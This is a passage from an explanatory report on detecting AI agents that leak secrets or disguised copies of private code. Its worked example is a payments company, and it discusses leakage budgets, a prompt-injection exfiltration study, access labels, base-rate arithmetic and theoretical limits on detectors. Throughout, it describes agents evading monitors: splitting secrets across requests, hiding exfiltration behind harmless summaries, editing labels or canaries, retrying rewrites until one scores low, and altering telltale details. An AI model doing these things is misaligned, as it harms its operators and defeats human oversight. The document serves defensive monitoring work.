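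A message that reveals nothing scores zero, because the probability of the real secret stays at 1/17. A message that raises the probability to 25% scores 2.1 bits, and one that makes the secret certain scores about 4.09 bits, the maximum for one message. If the budget for the conversation is 10 bits and each message scores 2.1, the monitor would block the fifth message because it would put the total over budget.

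Chauhan and Revankar tested this on 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight small leaks. The running total caught 90% of them, after nine turns on average, and blocked no innocent conversations. LlamaGuard, which judged each message separately, caught 12%, and a search for canaries caught 6%.

Most of the missed conversations leaked early and ended before the total reached the limit. Starting a new conversation also resets the total unless the company stores it elsewhere. The score is a learned estimate that can be too low, so staying under the limit doesn't prove that little has leaked.

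Budgets also work poorly for protecting information that is valuable but short. The six yes-or-no answers that would give away the 47-minute limit reveal at most one bit each, so an agent could leak the whole limit without using up a ten-bit budget. The monitor has not been tested on paraphrased documents, where the network would have to recognise a reworded idea instead of parts of a fixed string.

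### Watching outgoing traffic

Chauhan and Revankar's system doesn't inspect what the agent passes to its tools, which they call a severe blind spot. Lan and colleagues show in *Silent Egress* how much information can leave that way. They asked an agent that ran on a 7-billion-parameter model and had a secret in its context to summarise web pages containing hidden instructions.

The agent sent a request to the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, and in nearly all of those it gave the user a harmless-looking summary. It never contacted that server in 120 runs with ordinary pages, so an unexpected connection is a very good warning sign.

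The contents of a single request are less reliable evidence. When the hidden instructions told the agent to split the secret into four parts, the first request visibly contained sensitive data in only 26.3% of runs, down from 96.7%. A monitor therefore has to examine requests together. Splitting also made the attack fail more often, because the small model had trouble following the longer instructions.

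Controls on the destination worked better than instructions to the model. Lan and colleagues tested each defence in 30 runs. When they told the agent never to follow instructions from web pages, it still sent the secret in two thirds of the runs. An allowlist, which permits connections only to approved sites, stopped every attempt.

The payments company can't rely on an allowlist alone, because its agent has to reach the public library. Traffic records would show an approved agent sending code to an approved site. They might reveal an unusually large upload, like the 16-megabyte archive in July, but a sentence about retry limits would look like any other small edit. The company needs a label that stays with the text until it leaves the company's systems, so that the sentence can be recognised as restricted.

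### The access each method needs

| Method | What the company must control or see | What an alarm shows | Effect of paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | The protected files and the published output | A planted item has left | Usually removes it |
| Watermark in documents | The documents' wording, a secret key and a fairly long output | Marked wording has survived | Weakens it with each changed word |
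| Access labels | Every tool, file store and memory the agent uses | The agent had read restricted material | None |
| Activation probe | The model's internal states | The model is in a state typical of credential theft | Little for credentials, untested for documents |
| Running leakage score | The secret and every message | The messages together point to the secret | Untested for documents |
| Traffic records | All outgoing connections | Data went to a particular place | None on the destination, but the content is harder to recognise |

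A company that rents a model from an outside provider can use all of these methods except the activation probe. Access labels take the most work because leaving even one tool unlabelled can make them ineffective. However, they are the only one of these methods that can still link a thoroughly reworded text to restricted material. Their drawback is that they also flag everything else the agent writes after reading that material.

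The company has to protect the monitoring data from an uncooperative agent as carefully as it protects the source code. The agent could leave the canaries out of the material it copies if it could read the canary list, or label its output as public if it could edit its own labels. The labels, the canary list and the traffic logs therefore belong with the session record, on a system the agent has no tools to open.

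## Error rates, repeated attempts and the limits of checking outputs

Suppose the payments company grows until its agents send out a million messages, documents and code changes a day, ten of which are disguised copies. A monitor with a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches seven of the ten. It also flags 1% of the rest, so reviewers get about 10,000 false alarms, and only one flag in 1,430 is a true case.

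### When copies are rare

If each flag took five minutes to check, the company would need more than 100 full-time reviewers. If it could check only 100 flags a day, chosen at random, it would find a disguised copy about once every two weeks.

Bayes' theorem shows which part of the monitor to improve:

odds that a flagged item is a copy = odds before the check × recall / false-positive rate

The odds before the check are about 1 to 100,000. A flag multiplies them by 70 (70% recall divided by a 1% false-positive rate), giving 70 to 100,000. Perfect recall would raise the multiplier to 100, whereas a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise it to 700.

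*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) reached the same conclusion about software that searches computer logs for intrusions. Its example has a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. If the software catches 70% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 of the other records, about 58% of alarms are true. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are true, even if it catches every intrusion. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring alarms when so few were true.

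A detector's precision in a laboratory test can be very different from its precision in use. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the example of a detector that correctly classifies 95% of AI-written essays and 95% of human ones. If half of all essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are right. If only 1% are AI-written, that figure drops to 16%.

Some monitors raise few alarms. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported OpenAI's figures for a system that reviews the company's internal coding agents. In five months the system covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, at most one per 10,000 sessions, and none at the highest severity. Many of the alerts were caused by OpenAI's own tests. The system looks for misbehaviour in general, and the number of alerts doesn't show how much it missed. It flagged everything that employees had reported separately, but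 employees would be unlikely to notice a disguised copy.

### Checking only what follows a restricted read

Access labels let the company limit its checks to what agents write after reading restricted material. Suppose this is 2% of all items, or 20,000 a day. The table shows how the same monitor would perform on these items, and how the result changes if two of the assumptions fail.

| Items checked | Copies among them | False-positive rate | Copies caught | False alarms | Flags that are true |
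|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 10 | 1% | 7 | 10,000 | 0.07% |
| 20,000 with a label | 10 | 1% | 7 | 200 | 3.4% |
| 20,000 with a label, harder to judge | 10 | 5% | 7 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 20,000 with a label, two copies unlabelled | 8 | 1% | 5.6 on average | 200 | 2.7% |

The false-positive rate could easily rise, because an agent that has just read private payment code is probably working on payments, and its honest output will resemble that code more than the average item does. Even so, 1,000 false alarms are a tenth of the original number. Unlabelled copies are a more serious problem, since the monitor never examines them. They could come from an agent's memory or from a message board that nobody knew about.

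### Choosing the best of several rewrites

A recall of 70% also assumes that the agent makes one attempt. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, the study from Luxembourg, 42 of 54 rewrites (78%) scored below 25% with JPlag. If each attempt has an independent probability p of scoring below the threshold, the probability that at least one of n attempts does so is:

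1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.78 and three attempts, this is 1 − 0.22³, or about 0.99.

Attempts are not really independent, because some programs are harder to disguise than others. All nine rewrites of the document translator scored below 25%, but only four of the nine rewrites of Heretic did. For Heretic alone, the formula gives 83% for three attempts. In practice, three attempts were always enough to get a score below 25%. The lowest score for each of the 18 combinations of project and model was at most 17.2%. In 16 of the 18, at least one rewrite also passed the behavioural test.

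A stricter threshold helps only a little. If the monitor flagged everything scoring above 10.5%, the highest score between rewrites of different projects, 22 of the 54 rewrites (41%) would still go unflagged. At that rate, an agent would have a 79% chance of evading the monitor at least once in three attempts and a 93% chance in five.

### Why the agent should not see the score

These figures assume that the agent can tell which rewrite scored lowest. If it can't, and it publishes one of three versions at random, its chance of escaping a flag stays at 78%. If it publishes all three, the chance that none is flagged falls to 47% (0.78³).

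Feedback from a detector also lets someone train a paraphraser to evade it. Shill and Nandi note that paraphrasers built for evasion defeat detectors far more reliably than DIPPER does, which was not trained for that purpose.

The company can restrict feedback by sending the monitor's results only to reviewers. The agent may still learn from a failed upload that the monitor flagged something. If the company lets it resubmit freely, it can try again after each failure. If the first flag instead stops the agent and starts a review, the agent's chance of getting a rewrite past the monitor stays at 78%.

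Hiding the threshold would hinder an agent less than using a check it can't reproduce, such as one that uses a private model or a secret list of canaries. An agent with its own copy of JPlag can't know when a score is low enough, but it can test several versions and keep the one that scores lowest.

Combining checks can reduce false alarms. Suppose two checks each have a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent. Among the 20,000 labelled items, both checks would flag an average of 4.9 of the ten copies and only two innocent items, so about 71% of the items flagged by both would be copies. At least one check would flag an average of 9.1 copies and about 400 innocent items. The company could hold every item that either check flags and have people first read those flagged by both.

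Two checks on the same output are rarely independent. In the Luxembourg study, rewrites with low JPlag scores also tended to keep fewer of the original's distinctive facts. Twelve of the 25 rewrites that scored above 15% contained more of these facts than the independently written control, compared with three of the 11 that scored below 6%. A second check is more useful if it relies on evidence that rewriting doesn't change.

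OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a broader, layered system. It starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

### A limit that applies to every detector

A better detector can reduce errors only up to a point. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit on how well any detector can distinguish AI-written text from human text. The proof works for any two groups, including disguised copies and independent works made for the same task.

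The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV), which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. To calculate it, add up the differences between the probabilities of each possible observation and divide by two. Suppose a monitor can only sort public functions by how closely they resemble the private one:

| Resemblance | Independent works | Disguised copies |
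|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 40% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 50% | 30% |

The differences are 20, 0 and 20 percentage points, so TV is 0.2.

TV is also the largest possible gap between the share of copies and the share of independent works that any rule flags. In this example, flagging only high resemblance catches 40% of copies and 20% of independent works, and no other rule produces a wider gap. For every detector:

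recall ≤ false-positive rate + TV

Now plot recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under this curve equals the AUROC. The highest possible curve starts at a recall of TV and rises in a straight line until it reaches 1, where the false-positive rate is 1 − TV. It then stays at 1. The area under the sloping part is a trapezium with sides TV and 1 and width 1 − TV, and the area under the flat part is a rectangle of height 1 and width TV. Adding them gives:

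AUROC ≤ (1 − TV)(1 + TV)/2 + TV = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With TV = 0.2, the areas are 0.48 and 0.20, so no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. The best detector for the table above reaches only 0.63, because not every pair of distributions can reach the formula's maximum.

The limit on recall is more useful to the payments company. With TV = 0.2 and a false-positive rate of 1%, recall can't exceed 21%, so the monitor would catch at most about two of the ten daily copies. Reaching 70% recall would require a TV of at least 0.69. Sadasivan and colleagues calculate that, at the same false-positive rate, recall can't exceed 90% even with a TV of 0.89.

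No one seems to have measured TV for disguised copies, and 0.2 is only an illustration, but test results can provide a minimum. The best detector that Hu and colleagues ran on their whole benchmark of rewritten repositories had an AUROC of 0.66, which is possible only if TV is at least 0.175. TV could be much higher, since a better detector might find differences this one missed. Poor results from existing detectors therefore don't prove that detection is impossible.

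The agent also can't make TV very small if it has to keep an unusual detail. If every useful copy of the retry function contains the number 47 and only one in 1,000 independently written functions does, that detail alone gives a TV of 0.999. But an agent could change the 47 minutes to 45, which many programmers might choose anyway. The altered copy would be almost as useful to a competitor and much harder to trace.

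Total variation distance (TV) depends on what the monitor can observe. As Schnell explains, a better algorithm can't recover information that the evidence doesn't contain, but additional evidence can increase TV. If every agent that made a copy had opened the private function, compared with 5% of the agents that worked independently, a reliable record of file access would raise TV to at least 0.95, however thoroughly the agents rewrote what they copied.

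### Many samples from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a monitor often has more than one sample. If all the samples come from the same source, small differences add up. The number of independent samples required grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance, so halving TV roughly quadruples that number.

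In the example above, 40% of disguised copies closely resemble the private function, compared with 20% of independent works. Suppose an agent publishes 100 functions, either all copied from private ones or all independent. A monitor that flags the agent if at least 30 of its functions closely resemble private ones would catch about 98% of copying agents and flag about 1% of innocent ones. The same weak evidence limits recall to 21% when the monitor judges a single function.

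This helps against an agent that copies a whole repository piece by piece, but much less against one that mixes copies with honest work. If only one function in ten is a copy, the total variation distance between the agent's functions and independent ones falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and the monitor needs about 100 times as many functions to tell them apart. If the copied material is a single sentence about the 47-minute limit, the monitor may have no second sample.

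Samples from the same agent are also not fully independent, because functions in one project share a design. Chakraborty and colleagues show that dependence increases the number of samples required. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that their analysis also assumes both distributions are known. The payments company could estimate the distribution for innocent work using agents without access to its private code, but it would have few confirmed disguised copies for estimating the other distribution.

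In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second passage would normally raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else about the paired data may have helped. In another test, paraphrasing lowered detection performance by about 15%, but longer texts remained easier to detect.

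### What a rewrite costs and risks

Rewriting a repository takes little time. In the Luxembourg study, the median rewriting session took 18 minutes in the first set of 15 rewrites and 30 minutes in the later set of 54, where repair added a median of 20 minutes. At the later pace, three attempts with repair would take about two and a half hours, or less if the agent ran them in parallel.

The rewritten code may not work, however. In the first set, 14 of the 15 rewrites failed the behavioural test before repair. In the later set, eight of the 54 never passed, including six of the nine rewrites of the speech generator. Some that passed may still have had faults in code the tests didn't run.

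Testing and repair also leave a longer record of activity. In 10 of the first 15 cases, repair used more tokens than rewriting. The later rewrites averaged about 10 million tokens each, including repair. An agent that disguises code carefully may have to open the original repeatedly and compare the two versions' results. A monitor could look for this pattern in a protected session record, but not in the published code alone.

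Paraphrasing a text usually loses little of its meaning. Sadasivan and colleagues had people rate passages that a small Llama 2 model had paraphrased repeatedly. The raters judged that 92% of passages preserved the content well after one round, and 80% after five. Current models would probably preserve more.

Such ratings can miss a small but serious error. The bank in the payments example deletes its record of a request after 48 minutes. If a paraphrase changed the limit from 47 to 49 minutes, most readers would still say it preserved the passage well, but anyone who followed the new limit might charge a customer twice.

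### Do better models help the disguiser or the monitor?

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will get harder as models improve, because their text will become more like human text, lowering TV. They estimated TV for four sizes of GPT-2 and found that it fell as the models got larger. To make the calculation manageable, they sorted all tokens into five groups, so they measured only coarse patterns in the text of an old model. The same reasoning could apply to copying if better models produce rewrites that look more like independent work.

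Chakraborty and colleagues are more optimistic about detection. They doubt that models will match the full variety of human writing exactly, and any difference that remains becomes detectable with enough samples. Better models should also make better monitors. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main way developers oversee the agents they run internally, and developers often build these monitors from their own internal models.

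The disguiser has the advantage when the monitor sees only a single finished output, because a better monitor gets closer to the limit set by total variation distance, while a better disguiser can lower that limit. The monitor can overcome this if its operator controls which files the agent reads and keeps a reliable log of the agent's actions. Better rewriting won't remove a file access from the log, and better models can help the monitor read long logs.

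The operator can also collect new evidence. Schnell contrasts a detector, which has only a finished essay, with a teacher, who can question the student. The payments company could ask its agent to cite a public source for the 47-minute limit. An uncooperative agent might invent one, but the company could check whether the source exists and contains the number.

### Limits and consequences that need no proof of copying

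Schnell distinguishes four claims: that a text resembles AI writing, that AI produced it, that a particular student used AI, and that the student broke a rule. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, and a school should establish all four before punishing anyone. A company that only wants to keep its code private can hold back an agent's output on much weaker evidence, because a wrong decision causes some delay and repeated work.

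The company can rely less on detection by giving each agent only the files its task requires. This lowers the number of outputs to check and the amount any one agent can leak. If 0.5% of a million daily items followed a restricted read, checking those items with a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 50 false alarms a day, compared with 200 if 2% of items followed one.

Limits on outbound volume also help. An agent that could publish only 50 lines of code a day would need 100 days to leak a rewritten repository of 5,000 lines, and the monitor could collect many samples in that time. Limiting the number of uploads would also restrict repeated attempts. Neither limit would stop a 17-word sentence about retry limits, so the company has to protect short, valuable facts mainly by restricting who can read them.

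When the monitor flags an output, the company can have another agent redo the task without access to the restricted material, so it would not need to decide whether the original output was a copy. With 207 flags a day and ten minutes for each task, this would take about 35 hours of agent time a day. If the company's instructions to the new agent contain restricted details, the new output could leak them too.

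Some violations are easier to establish than copying, such as opening files unrelated to the agent's task, changing its own logs or repeatedly submitting versions of a blocked upload. The company can treat any one of these as enough reason to suspend the agent's access to private files or its ability to publish.
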